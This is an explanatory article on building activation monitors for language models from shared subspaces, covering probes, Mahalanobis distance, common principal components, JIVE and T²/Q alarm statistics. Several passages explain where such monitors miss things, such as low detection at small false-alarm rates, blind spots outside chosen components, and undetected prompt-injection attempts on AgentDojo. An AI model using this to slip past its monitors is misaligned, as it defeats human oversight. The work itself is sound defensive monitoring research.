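# Shared subspaces for monitoring language model activations across tasks

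## What does it mean for one monitor to serve many tasks?

Activation monitoring means checking a language model's internal computations, while the model runs, for signs of trouble, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or the model being about to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A monitor is a rule that turns these numbers into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually fit a monitor to one task at a time, where a task is a group of similar inputs, such as medical questions, coding requests, or the items of one benchmark. But a model in general use is given many tasks, including some that its developers never thought of. Researchers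 are therefore interested in a shared monitor, which would use the same small set of directions to describe the model's activations on every task.

### Activations and probes

Most current language models consist of a stack of layers that share a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its output to it. An activation is the vector that the sum holds for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, an activation has 8,192 entries, so it is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Its position depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so the word "bank" has a different activation in a text about rivers than in a text about fraud.

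A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations with labelled examples. The linear kind gives each entry of the activation *x* a weight, adds up the weighted entries and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the score grows as an activation moves along it. To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect texts labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, run the model on them, and store the activations from one layer. They then adjust *w* and *b* until the scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, are close to the labels. Each token in a text gets its own score, and the simplest probes average these scores.

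McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, whose context suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one not, on subjects from pets to military espionage, and then write short texts about them in four languages and several tones. About 8,000 texts remained after they removed those that were ambiguous or could be classified from a few words alone. The probe uses activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. One weight vector scores each token, and another determines how much that token counts in the average.

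Probes are attractive because they add little computation. A company that already answers its users with Llama-3.3-70B has computed the activations, so running a probe on them takes only about 16,000 more operations per token. Having a separate 8-billion-parameter model read the same text takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to guard user-facing versions of Gemini against misuse for cyberattacks. They also warn that probes are fragile, and that one trained on short prompts tends to fail on long ones.

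An activation is a fixed function of the input. Gao (2026) concludes from this, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, that an activation cannot contain any information about harm that the full input lacks. The model only converts the text into a form that lets a probe get the answer with a very simple rule.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score. The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that score above it, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring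 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The high-stakes probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from outside sources, including medical transcripts and conversations in which a model calls software tools. GPT-4o labelled those datasets too, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which human spot checks largely supported. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model classifier in the comparison. The probe can have a high AUROC and still miss these cases because AUROC averages over all pairs of texts, while detection at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores. An operator with millions of harmless requests a day has to care about those few texts because even a small false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

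Gao found the same gap on the same benchmark with a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it detected only 64% of positive cases when false alarms were limited to 5%. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That result is provisional because Gao's plan had called for at least 40 such cases. False alarms also become more likely over longer jobs. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step job has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of causing at least one.

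An average over several tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose ten tasks have equal traffic, and the false-alarm rate is 1% on nine of them and 41% on the tenth. The overall rate of 5% looks fine, but people working on the tenth task get false alarms far more often. Such differences between tasks are plausible. McKenzie and colleagues found that the relation between their probe's score and the actual share of high-stakes cases varied across datasets and was notably poor on a set of mental-health posts.

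"One monitor" can mean the same weights and threshold for every task, or only a shared set of directions, with the mean, weights or threshold fitted separately for each task. The parts of a monitor can fail separately, which is some argument for sharing only the directions. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless model updates shifted the false-alarm rate at a frozen threshold while AUROC changed little, and that resetting the threshold on known harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

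### Mean, covariance and principal components

If a model's activations had only two entries, each token could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the tokens of one task would form a cloud. The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix describes its shape. The matrix contains the variance of each entry, which is the average squared deviation from the mean, and the covariance of the two entries, which is the average product of their deviations. The covariance is positive when the entries tend to rise and fall together. If both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, the cloud is a slanted oval, long from bottom left to top right and narrow in the perpendicular direction.

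The principal components are the axes of this oval. The first is the direction in which the cloud varies most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on when there are more dimensions. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Here the variance is 9 along the long axis and 1 along the short one, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total.

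Projecting a dot onto the long axis means moving it at right angles to the axis until it lands there, then keeping only its position along the axis. In 8,192 dimensions, we can project onto *k* directions in the same way, where each direction has length one and is at right angles to the others. These directions form an orthonormal basis, and the space they span is a subspace. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the directions and *μ* is the mean, then *U*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*) gives the *k* coordinates of the projection and discards any component at right angles to the subspace.

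Suppose one dot lies 3 units right and 3 up from the centre, a distance of 4.2, and another lies 2 right and 2 down, a distance of 2.8. The second dot is nearer but more unusual, because the cloud hardly extends in its direction. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the squared distance along each principal component by the variance along that component, which gives 18/9 = 2 for the first dot and 8/1 = 8 for the second.

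Activations on trusted data are enough to build a monitor without any harmful examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the mean and covariance of these activations at each layer, then scores a new activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Monitors like this are useful because new attacks keep appearing, and a classifier trained on old ones may miss them, as Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. In their tests on six models, however, Mahalanobis distance was less accurate on known harms, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained with labels. Labelled and unlabelled methods can also be combined. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models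 trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and found that adding an unlabelled detector, such as Mahalanobis distance, consistently raised the share of misaligned outputs caught.

### Why share a basis

The best-developed argument for sharing concerns labels. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study an idealised case in which every task's answer is a linear function of a *d*-dimensional input plus noise, and the weight vectors of all the tasks lie in one subspace of *k* dimensions. Someone who starts from scratch on a new task with *n* labelled examples faces an error of order *d*/*n*. Someone who has already fitted the subspace on *T* earlier tasks, with *m* examples each, has only *k* weights left to find, and the error is of order

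*dk*/(*mT*) + *k*/*n*

With *d* = 8,192 and, for illustration, *k* = 50, the part of the error that depends on the new task's labels shrinks about 160-fold. The other part comes from estimating the shared basis. For it to be small, the earlier tasks together need roughly *k* times as many labels as one task would need alone, so on these bounds sharing saves labels overall only once there are more than about *k* tasks. In practice, probes also need fewer labels than the pessimistic *d*/*n* suggests. McKenzie and colleagues trained a useful probe on fewer texts than there were dimensions, and as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved it.

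Sharing a subspace also helps monitors fitted without labels, because it makes covariance easier to estimate. A covariance matrix in 8,192 dimensions has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer examples than dimensions shows zero variance in some directions, so computing Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by zero. In a shared subspace of 50 dimensions, each task's covariance matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries, which a modest sample is enough to estimate. Sharing also reduces auditing, since there is one basis to inspect and to retest after a model update, instead of possibly hundreds of separate monitors.

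The larger hope is that a basis fitted on enough tasks will also work for tasks that nobody sampled. McKenzie and colleagues say that having to choose concepts in advance and curate data for each is a practical obstacle, and that overlooked concepts become blind spots. With a shared basis, people would still have to choose the concepts, but they might have less data to curate. However, Chen and colleagues argue that activations have low-dimensional structure only locally, with a different subspace in each neighbourhood of similar inputs, and that methods that compress all activations into a single form do much worse. Their results are mixed on how much locality matters. Plain Mahalanobis distance over the full activation came within 0.003 AUROC of their best local method on two of the six models but fell behind by 0.076 on another. Because Mahalanobis distance does not compress the activations,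 its good results are not evidence that a small shared subspace would do as well.

### Shared variance and shared readout

It is still unclear what the tasks are supposed to share. Medical questions and coding requests could both produce the slanted oval described earlier, with the same centre and the same axes. The dangerous medical questions might lie toward the top right, along the oval, while the dangerous coding requests lie across it, on the lower right side. If half of the coding requests are dangerous, the centres of the two halves are 1.9 apart, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in that direction, then a probe that points across the oval would separate them almost perfectly, since the gap is about six standard deviations.

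Projecting both tasks onto the first principal component keeps 90% of the variance in each. This preserves the information a monitor needs for the medical questions but removes what it needs for the coding requests, because dangerous and harmless code now overlap. The two tasks share their high-variance directions but not their readouts, the directions that distinguish the labels. Keeping both axes would solve the problem in this example because there are only two. With 8,192 dimensions, keeping every direction that might carry some label would mean giving up the small basis.

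The reverse can also happen. If the coding oval is rotated 90 degrees, it runs from top left to bottom right, and the long axes of the two ovals are at right angles. A comparison of first principal components would then show no overlap. But if the dangerous requests in both tasks lie toward the top right, one probe direction works for both.

Published detectors look for anomalies in different dimensions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) works with the change in activation from one layer to the next and places the most informative anomalies in the low-variance dimensions of that change. It therefore divides each entry by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to small shifts in entries that normally vary little. The work on "quirky" models, by contrast, tried a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses only the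 top principal components, which would miss such a shift outside those components.

The theorem of Du and colleagues makes separate assumptions about shared readouts and shared variance. For readouts, all the tasks' weight vectors must lie in one subspace, and those of the earlier tasks must together span it. For variance, the earlier tasks need only vary enough in every direction in which the new task varies. This is a weaker condition than common principal components, the statistical model in which all groups have the same axes. The theorem's basis is learned from labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover a basis made from principal components, which use no labels, however much of the variance that basis captures.

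## How do statisticians find a basis that several groups share?

Statisticians have established methods for finding directions that several groups share. These methods require each group's covariance matrix but no labels, so they deal with shared variance rather than shared readouts. The best known is common principal components (CPC), which Bernhard Flury proposed in 1984. Biologists have often used it to compare the body proportions of related animals, with species or sexes as the groups and bone measurements as the variables. For a language model, the groups are tasks and the variables are the entries of an activation.

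### Common principal components

Suppose we have computed the within-task covariance Σₜ of each task *t*, which is the covariance of its activations around that task's own mean. Under Flury's model,

Σₜ = *B* *L*ₜ *B*ᵀ

The columns of *B* are orthonormal axes that every task shares, and the diagonal matrix *L*ₜ holds task *t*'s variances along them. From one task to another, the cloud of activations can stretch or shrink along these axes, but it can't rotate. Flury (1986), in *Asymptotic Theory for Common Principal Component Analysis*, states the equivalent condition that a single orthogonal matrix makes all the covariance matrices diagonal at once. Two tasks' covariance matrices have common axes exactly when Σ₁Σ₂ = Σ₂Σ₁, so one can check for common axes without computing eigenvectors. Tsukuda and Matsuura (2020), in *Limit theorem associated with Wishart matrices with application to hypothesis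 testing*, use this condition to build a test.

In the CPC model, the order of the axes by variance can differ between tasks. The model holds exactly for the medical oval and the rotated coding oval from the earlier example, even though their first principal components are at right angles. Both ovals have the two diagonals of the page as axes, and the variances along these diagonals are 9 and 1 for the medical questions and 1 and 9 for the coding requests.

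CPC does depend on the units of the variables. If we double the first entry of every activation in this example, the covariance matrices become

(20, 8; 8, 5) and (20, −8; −8, 5)

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their product now depends on the order of multiplication, so the common axes are gone. Rescaling activations before the analysis, which is routine in machine learning, can therefore create or destroy the very structure that the analysis is looking for.

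The model reduces the number of quantities to estimate, but many remain. Ten unrelated covariance matrices in 8,192 dimensions have about 336 million distinct entries. With common axes, the count falls to 33.6 million, nearly all of which describe *B*. Each additional task adds only 8,192 variances.

### A ladder of claims

CPC is one of several claims about how much the groups share. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, and its last column gives the number of quantities to estimate for three tasks in four dimensions.

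| Claim | What each task has to itself | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal covariances: Σₜ = Σ | nothing | 10 |
| Proportional covariances: Σₜ = *c*ₜΣ | one overall scale | 12 |
| Common components: Σₜ = *B* *L*ₜ *B*ᵀ | its variance along each axis | 18 |
| Partial common components, here two of the four axes | its variances and its other two axes | 20 |
| Common subspace, here a plane | its variances and all its axes, inside the plane and outside it | 22 |
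| Nothing shared | its whole covariance matrix | 30 |

If the covariances are equal, one Mahalanobis distance works for every task after subtracting each task's mean. If they are proportional, each task also needs a scale factor, because the clouds of activations have the same shape but different sizes. If the tasks share only their components, each needs its own list of variances. If they share only a plane, each task's activations may form an oval with a different orientation within that plane.

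Each claim implies the ones below it as long as we keep to the same directions. This no longer holds if "common subspace" means the span of each task's largest components. Schott tests that hypothesis in *Some Tests For Common Principal Component Subspaces In Several Groups*. For example, the ovals at right angles share both axes, but their one-dimensional leading subspaces differ.

Flury applied this ladder of models to four skull measurements from male and female voles of two species. Hoff (2008) describes the analysis in *A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation*. Flury rejected equal covariances and then proportional ones, and suggested a model with a single shared axis, which reflects the animal's overall size. Statisticians have since worked mainly on models lower on the ladder, which require the groups to share less. *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance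 matrices via a partially shared subspace* (2026) calls Flury's original model the most rigid form of sharing, because every group must have the same eigenvectors, and reviews a series of models that relax it.

### Pooled and total covariance

The simplest way to get one basis is to average the within-task covariances and take the principal components of the average. This average is the pooled covariance,

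*W* = Σ *w*ₜΣₜ

with the sum running over tasks. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1 and are usually proportional to the number of activations from each task. If CPC holds, the common axes are eigenvectors of *W*, and the proof takes two lines:

*W* = Σ *w*ₜ *B* *L*ₜ *B*ᵀ = *B* (Σ *w*ₜ*L*ₜ) *B*ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is diagonal because it is an average of diagonal matrices. Each column of *B* is therefore an eigenvector of *W*, and its eigenvalue is the column's average variance.

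A pooled covariance always has a full set of orthonormal eigenvectors, even when it averages the covariances of tasks that share no axes. Finding a pooled basis is therefore not evidence that the tasks share axes.

Total covariance is what we get by throwing all the activations together and measuring deviations from the overall mean. It equals the pooled covariance plus a term for the differences between task means:

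total = *W* + Σ *w*ₜ(*μ*ₜ − *μ*)(*μ*ₜ − *μ*)ᵀ

Here *μ*ₜ is the mean of task *t* and *μ* is the overall mean. The extra term can strongly affect the leading components, because the mean activations for medical questions and coding requests may well be far apart. With *T* tasks, the term spans at most *T* − 1 dimensions. Those dimensions show which task an activation comes from, which an operator usually already knows.

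### Three tasks with four axes

Suppose tasks A, B and C have the same four axes, satisfy CPC exactly, and supply equal amounts of data.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Axis 4 | Variance kept by three pooled components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Task B | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Task C | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 79% |
| Pooled | 10 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.07 | 93% |

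A researcher who keeps three pooled components will keep axes 1, 2 and 3, because axis 4 has the smallest average variance. Those three axes keep 93% of the variance overall but lose a fifth of task C's, because axis 4 is the second most important axis for that task. Three axes chosen for task C alone would have kept 96% of its variance. The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If tasks A and B split the remainder evenly, task C has to supply about 49% of the data before axis 4 enters the top three. A pooled basis therefore best fits the tasks with the most data or the largest variances, and someone has to decide whether that suits the monitor.

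Total covariance would give a different basis. Suppose the means of tasks A and B coincide, and the mean of task C lies 6 units away along axis 4. This difference adds 8 to the total variance along axis 4 without changing the variation within any task. The variance along axis 4 rises to 9.07, which makes it the second component. The basis now includes task C's axis but has room for only one direction from the plane of axes 2 and 3, so task A or task B can lose up to 26% of its variance. If the means instead differed along a direction slanted relative to the common axes, the components of the total covariance would tilt away from those axes, even though CPC still holds.

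The example also shows that pooling can find the plane containing two axes without finding the axes themselves. Axes 2 and 3 have the same pooled variance, 1.83, so the pooled cloud is circular in their plane. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane are then equally good eigenvectors, and a computer will return an arbitrary pair. A near-tie has much the same effect when the sample is limited.

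The tie doesn't affect projection, since any two perpendicular directions in the plane span it. It causes errors when a monitor treats the directions as uncorrelated and divides by the variance along each. If the computer returns the two directions halfway between axes 2 and 3, task A has variance 2.5 along both. An activation 2 units from the mean along axis 2 is ordinary for task A, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, while one 2 units along axis 3 has a squared distance of 4/1 = 4. In the rotated basis both score 1.6, because the calculation leaves out the covariance of 1.5 between the two directions. An engineer can avoid this error by computing task A's full covariance inside the plane or by finding the actual axes.

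### Fitting the axes jointly

CPC can find the axes because it uses the separate covariance matrices and not just their average. In practice we have sample covariances *S*ₜ, and no orthogonal matrix will make all of them exactly diagonal. We therefore look for the matrix *B* that brings them as close to diagonal as possible. For any covariance matrix, the product of the diagonal entries is at least as large as the determinant, and the two are equal only if the matrix is diagonal. If the data are normally distributed, the maximum-likelihood axes are those that minimise

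Σ *n*ₜ ln [product of the diagonal entries of *B*ᵀ*S*ₜ*B* / determinant of *S*ₜ]

where *n*ₜ is the number of activations from task *t*.

No formula gives the minimum directly. Flury and Walter Gautschi published the standard algorithm in 1986, and it works on two axes at a time:

1. Start from any orthonormal set of axes, such as the pooled components.
2. Pick two axes, *h* and *j*. For each task, compute the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the activations in the plane of those axes.
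3. Add up these small matrices, giving each task the weight *n*ₜ(*λ*ₜₕ − *λ*ₜⱼ)/(*λ*ₜₕ*λ*ₜⱼ), where the *λ*s are the task's current variances along the two axes. Rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of the sum, recompute the variances and the weights, and repeat until the angle settles.
4. Go on to the next pair. After all the pairs have had a turn, start again, and stop when a whole round hardly moves any axis.
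5. Read each task's variances off the diagonal of *B*ᵀ*S*ₜ*B*.

The weights in step 3 separate axis 2 from axis 3. At the true axes, with equal samples, task A has a weight of (4 − 1)/(4 × 1) = 0.75, task B has −0.75 and task C has 0. Because task B's variances enter with a minus sign, the differences between the axes add up instead of cancelling as they do in the pooled covariance. The weighted sum is 2.25 along axis 2 and −2.25 along axis 3, so the axes are no longer tied. The likelihood is also clearly higher at the true axes. Turning axes 2 and 3 by 45 degrees raises the product of the two variances from 4 to 6.25 for both task A and task B. With 100 independent activations from each task, this lowers the log-likelihood by about 45.

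The algorithm becomes slow in high dimensions because it goes through every pair many times, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. There are 10 pairs in 5 dimensions, 1,225 in 50, and 33.6 million in the 8,192 dimensions of a Llama-3.3-70B activation. In *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions*, Browne and McNicholas (2013) timed the algorithm on five groups. It took 0.05 seconds in 5 dimensions, 4 seconds in 20 and 102 seconds in 50. They didn't run it in 100 dimensions because it would have taken too long.

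Browne and McNicholas's alternative moves all the axes at once. At each step it replaces the criterion with a simpler function that touches it at the current axes and lies above it everywhere else. One singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, minimises the simpler function, so the criterion can't go up. The best version took 2.3 seconds in 50 dimensions and 12.8 seconds in 100. In 50 dimensions it ended within 0.02% of the Flury–Gautschi solution, on average. An earlier method, which searches along one direction at a time through the space of orthogonal matrices, was equally fast but sometimes stopped early, on average 8.5% above the best solution in 20 dimensions. The covariance matrices in these tests were generated from random noise, so the figures describe speed and convergence, not how well the methods recover real common axes.

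Small samples remain a problem even with faster algorithms, because the likelihood contains the logarithms of variances and a small sample leaves some variances at zero. One solution is to reduce the dimension first and fit CPC in the reduced space. But if the reduction uses three pooled components, task C loses axis 4 before CPC can find it. It is safer to compute the leading components of each task separately and fit CPC in the space they span together. For ten tasks with 20 components each, that space has at most 200 dimensions.

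The data may also violate the assumption of normality. Bagnato and Punzo (2019), in *Unconstrained representation of orthogonal matrices with application to common principle components*, point out that CPC is quite sensitive to heavy tails, where moderately extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. They fit a heavier-tailed distribution and describe the orthogonal matrix by unconstrained numbers, so that ordinary optimisation software can search for it. This takes 28 numbers for the eight skull measurements in one of their datasets, but would take 33.6 million for activations.

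It is less clear how much harm fitting CPC does when the groups share only some of the axes. In *Cross-study analyses of microbial abundance using generalized common factor methods*, Hayes, Langille and Gu (2023) simulated two groups with 50 variables that shared either one axis or five, with samples of 200 and 100. Flury's method and a stepwise version of CPC both still did well, and the stepwise version appeared to do better when the shared signal was hard to detect. A competing model, which correctly assumed that only some axes were shared, was by far the slowest and failed in about a tenth of the runs.

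However, Hayes and colleagues' reason for wanting shared axes does not apply to monitoring. They compare bacterial counts from different laboratories and assume that variation common to all the studies is likely to be biological, while the rest reflects laboratory conditions. If so, discarding the rest cleans the data. In a language model, variation that occurs on only one task may be a normal part of that task or the first sign of an attack on it.

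### Sharing only a subspace

A monitor that computes each task's full covariance inside the shared subspace needs the tasks' subspaces to agree, but not their axes. Krzanowski published a way to compare subspaces in 1979, five years before Flury's model. The *k* leading components of each of two groups form the columns of matrices *U*₁ and *U*₂. The entries of *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂ are the cosines of the angles between individual components, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pairs already found.

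The sum of the squared cosines runs from 0, for subspaces at right angles, to *k*, for identical ones. *Krzanowski's Comparison of Subspaces*, the manual page for a function in the R package MCMCglmm, lists this sum as its measure of overall similarity, along with the angles and the direction halfway between each matched pair. Dividing the sum by *k* gives the mean squared cosine, or overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the components within either subspace doesn't change the overlap, so the tie between axes 2 and 3 doesn't affect it.

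The overlap depends heavily on the number of components, *k*. With two components each, tasks A and B share axis 1 but differ in the other, so their overlap is 0.5. With three each, both have axes 1, 2 and 3, so their overlap is 1. Tasks A and C have an overlap of only 0.67 with three components. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of components and how much variance they explain. Sampling error and chance also affect the overlap.

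Krzanowski's method extends to more than two groups. It finds the direction that maximizes the sum of the squared cosines of its angles to each group's subspace. This direction is the leading eigenvector of Σ *U*ₜ*U*ₜᵀ, and its eigenvalue is at most the number of groups. With two components per task, the eigenvalues in our example are 3 for axis 1 and 1 for each of the others, so all three tasks share axis 1, while axes 2, 3 and 4 each belong to a single task. The method weights every retained component equally, whatever its variance, whereas pooling gives more weight to tasks with large variances.

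In 1984, Krzanowski also proposed a shortcut for finding common axes, which compares the principal components of the pooled covariance with those of the total covariance. Bagnato and Punzo use this shortcut to choose starting values. Differences between task means can make the two sets of components differ even when CPC holds exactly, so a mismatch doesn't rule out common axes.

Franks and Hoff (2016), in *Shared Subspace Models for Multi-Group Covariance Estimation*, turn the common subspace into a full statistical model:

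Σₜ = *V* Ψₜ *V*ᵀ + *σ*ₜ²*I*

The columns of *V* span the shared subspace. Within it, each group's covariance matrix Ψₜ is unrestricted, so its axes can differ between groups. Outside the subspace, a group has the same variance *σ*ₜ² in every direction. The computation needed to fit the model depends mainly on the dimension of the subspace and much less on the number of variables. This made it possible to fit the model to gene activity data from leukaemia patients, with more than 3,000 genes and fewer than 100 patients in each group.

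They also propose checking each group by dividing the variance that the shared subspace captures by the variance that the group's own best subspace of the same size would capture, with a correction for noise. Without the correction, three pooled components score 1.00 for tasks A and B and 11/13.5 = 0.81 for task C. The poorer fit for task C was not visible in the overall figure of 93%. A low score for one group may mean that the subspace needs more dimensions or that the groups belong to different families. *K-Tensors* (2023) covers the case where the families are not known in advance, and sorts covariance matrices into clusters whose members have similar common components.

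Franks and Hoff warn that a large enough shared subspace always fits, because it can be the span of all the groups' own components. Ten unrelated tasks with five important directions each fit perfectly into 50 shared dimensions, which is under 1% of the 8,192 available. A small subspace that describes ten tasks well is therefore evidence of shared structure only if it is also clearly smaller than the tasks' separate subspaces combined, or if it works for a task that wasn't used to choose it.

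The model gives all directions outside the subspace equal variance, which is a crude simplification. Analysts often treat the variation in those directions as measurement noise. That is risky for a monitor, because in the work on layerwise fingerprints described earlier, the most informative anomalies appeared in low-variance dimensions.

### Axes that are similar but not equal

Most of the models on the ladder treat an axis as either identical across groups or unrelated. Hoff argues that this is often too extreme, and allows the axes to be similar. Each group has its own axes, which scatter around a central set. The probability density of a group's axes *u*ⱼ is proportional to

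exp(Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ)²)

where the *v*ᵢ are the central axes and the sum runs over all pairs *i* and *j*. The squared product is the squared cosine of the angle between a central axis and one of the group's axes, and the numbers *a*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ determine how much agreement matters. If they are all zero, every orientation is equally likely and the groups share nothing. If they are large and well separated, every group's axes lie close to the central ones, and the model approaches CPC. Because the numbers differ from axis to axis, some axes can be nearly common while others vary freely. The data determine them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a rung of the ladder beforehand.

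The estimate for each group is a compromise between its own covariance and the central axes. The fewer observations a group has, the more its estimated axes move toward the central ones. Hoff illustrates this with a health survey of 2,989 American adults, in which many states had few respondents. The same situation would arise in monitoring when a new task has only a few dozen activations.

Hoff also analyzed the vole data. The average squared cosine between each group's axes and the corresponding pooled axes was 0.98, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.96, so the first and last axes were the best preserved, but the middle two were still similar across groups. The hierarchical model reproduced this similarity. Flury's model with one shared axis underestimated it for the remaining axes, a model with no sharing also underestimated it, and a model with equal covariances overestimated it. The central axes were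 nearly identical to the eigenvectors of the pooled covariance, with each group weighted equally. This gives some support for using pooling alone, although the data had only four groups and four variables. Hoff's algorithm updates the axes in pairs, as Flury and Gautschi's does, and ran for 10,000 rounds on this small dataset, so it is impractical for full activations.

### Fitting shared and specific parts

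Another approach keeps the shared directions and gives each group some extra ones. Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE), which Eric Lock and colleagues introduced in 2013, splits each dataset into a joint part, an individual part and noise:

*X*ₜ = *J*ₜ + *I*ₜ + noise

In JIVE, the joint parts of all the datasets lie in one low-dimensional subspace, and each individual part lies in its own low-dimensional subspace orthogonal to the joint one. To fit the joint parts, JIVE subtracts the current individual parts, stacks the datasets, and finds the best joint approximation of a chosen dimension. It then subtracts the joint parts from the original datasets, approximates what is left of each one separately, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The original JIVE combines different measurements of the same samples. Tasks have the same variables but different samples, so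 applying JIVE to them requires transposing the data matrices.

In the three-task example, a one-dimensional joint part would be axis 1. With one individual dimension each, task A would get axis 2, task B axis 3 and task C axis 4. Two dimensions would then capture 93% of the variance in each task, so task C would no longer be at a disadvantage. However, the monitor would require a label for the current task, and a new task would start without an individual part.

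In *JIVEAdapter*, Abdali and Cameron (2026) brought JIVE to language models through fine-tuning. They train adapters, which are small additions to the weights of an otherwise frozen model. Each task's adapter is the sum of a joint matrix, which all the tasks use, and an individual matrix, which their method keeps at right angles to the joint one. They tested it with DeBERTaV3-base, a small model that classifies text, on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of eight language-understanding tasks each. When they trained on all eight tasks together, the average score on GLUE was 89.1, against 88.8 and 88.4 for two other multi-task adapters. On SuperGLUE it was 82.1, against 82.2 and 81.0. These differences are small, and they ran all the methods with a single random seed.

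Abdali and Cameron's tests on held-out tasks are more relevant here. They froze the joint part, left one task out of training, and then either trained a new individual part for that task or borrowed one from the most similar task and adjusted only its scale. When the tasks were five genres of text with the same kind of question, borrowing scored 89.3 and training scored 89.4. On the more varied SuperGLUE tasks, borrowing scored only 70.6, against 81.8 for training. The joint part was therefore not enough for a new task of a different kind, even with a borrowed individual part. These subspaces describe changes to a model's weights, though, and activations may behave differently.

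## How does a shared basis become a monitor?

A shared basis only describes activations, so to build a monitor, engineers also need a rule that turns an activation's position into a score, and a threshold for that score. If they have only normal data, they can measure how far an activation lies from normal activations, both inside the shared subspace and outside it. If they also have examples labelled harmful and harmless, they can train a probe on the coordinates inside the subspace.

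### Scoring without labels

Engineers in power stations and chemical plants use the unlabelled method to detect faulty sensors and equipment. Let the columns of *U* be the *k* shared directions, *μ* the mean of the normal activations, and *S* the covariance of their coordinates in the subspace. For a new activation *x*, they compute

*y* = *U*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*)

*T*² = *y*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*y*

*Q* = ‖*x* − *μ* − *Uy*‖²

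The statistic *T*² is the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the subspace. The vector *Uy* is the part of the deviation that the shared directions can reproduce. The residual statistic, *Q*, is the squared length of the rest. The monitor raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds its threshold.

In the three-task example, the pooled basis consists of axes 1, 2 and 3, so *Q* is the squared deviation along axis 4. Suppose an activation on task A lies 3, 2, 1 and 1 units from the mean along the four axes. With task A's own variances, *T*² = 9/10 + 4/4 + 1/1 = 2.9 and *Q* = 1. If the data are normally distributed, only 1% of task A activations have *T*² above 11.3, and only 1% have *Q* above 0.66. The monitor therefore flags this activation for its deviation outside the subspace, even though its position within the subspace is ordinary.

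Real activations may not be Gaussian, so it is safer to set the thresholds from data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure: compute both statistics on normal data held out from model fitting, then set each threshold at a high percentile. Either statistic can raise an alarm, so the procedure splits the permitted false-alarm rate between them. For an overall rate of 1%, each threshold is the 99.5th percentile, which in our example is 12.8 for *T*² and 0.79 for *Q*.

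According to *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026), *Q* is usually the default because it directly tests whether a sample has left the subspace and does not require dividing by variances. *T*² is useful when an anomaly stays inside the subspace but is extreme there, for example far out along a direction in which samples normally vary little.

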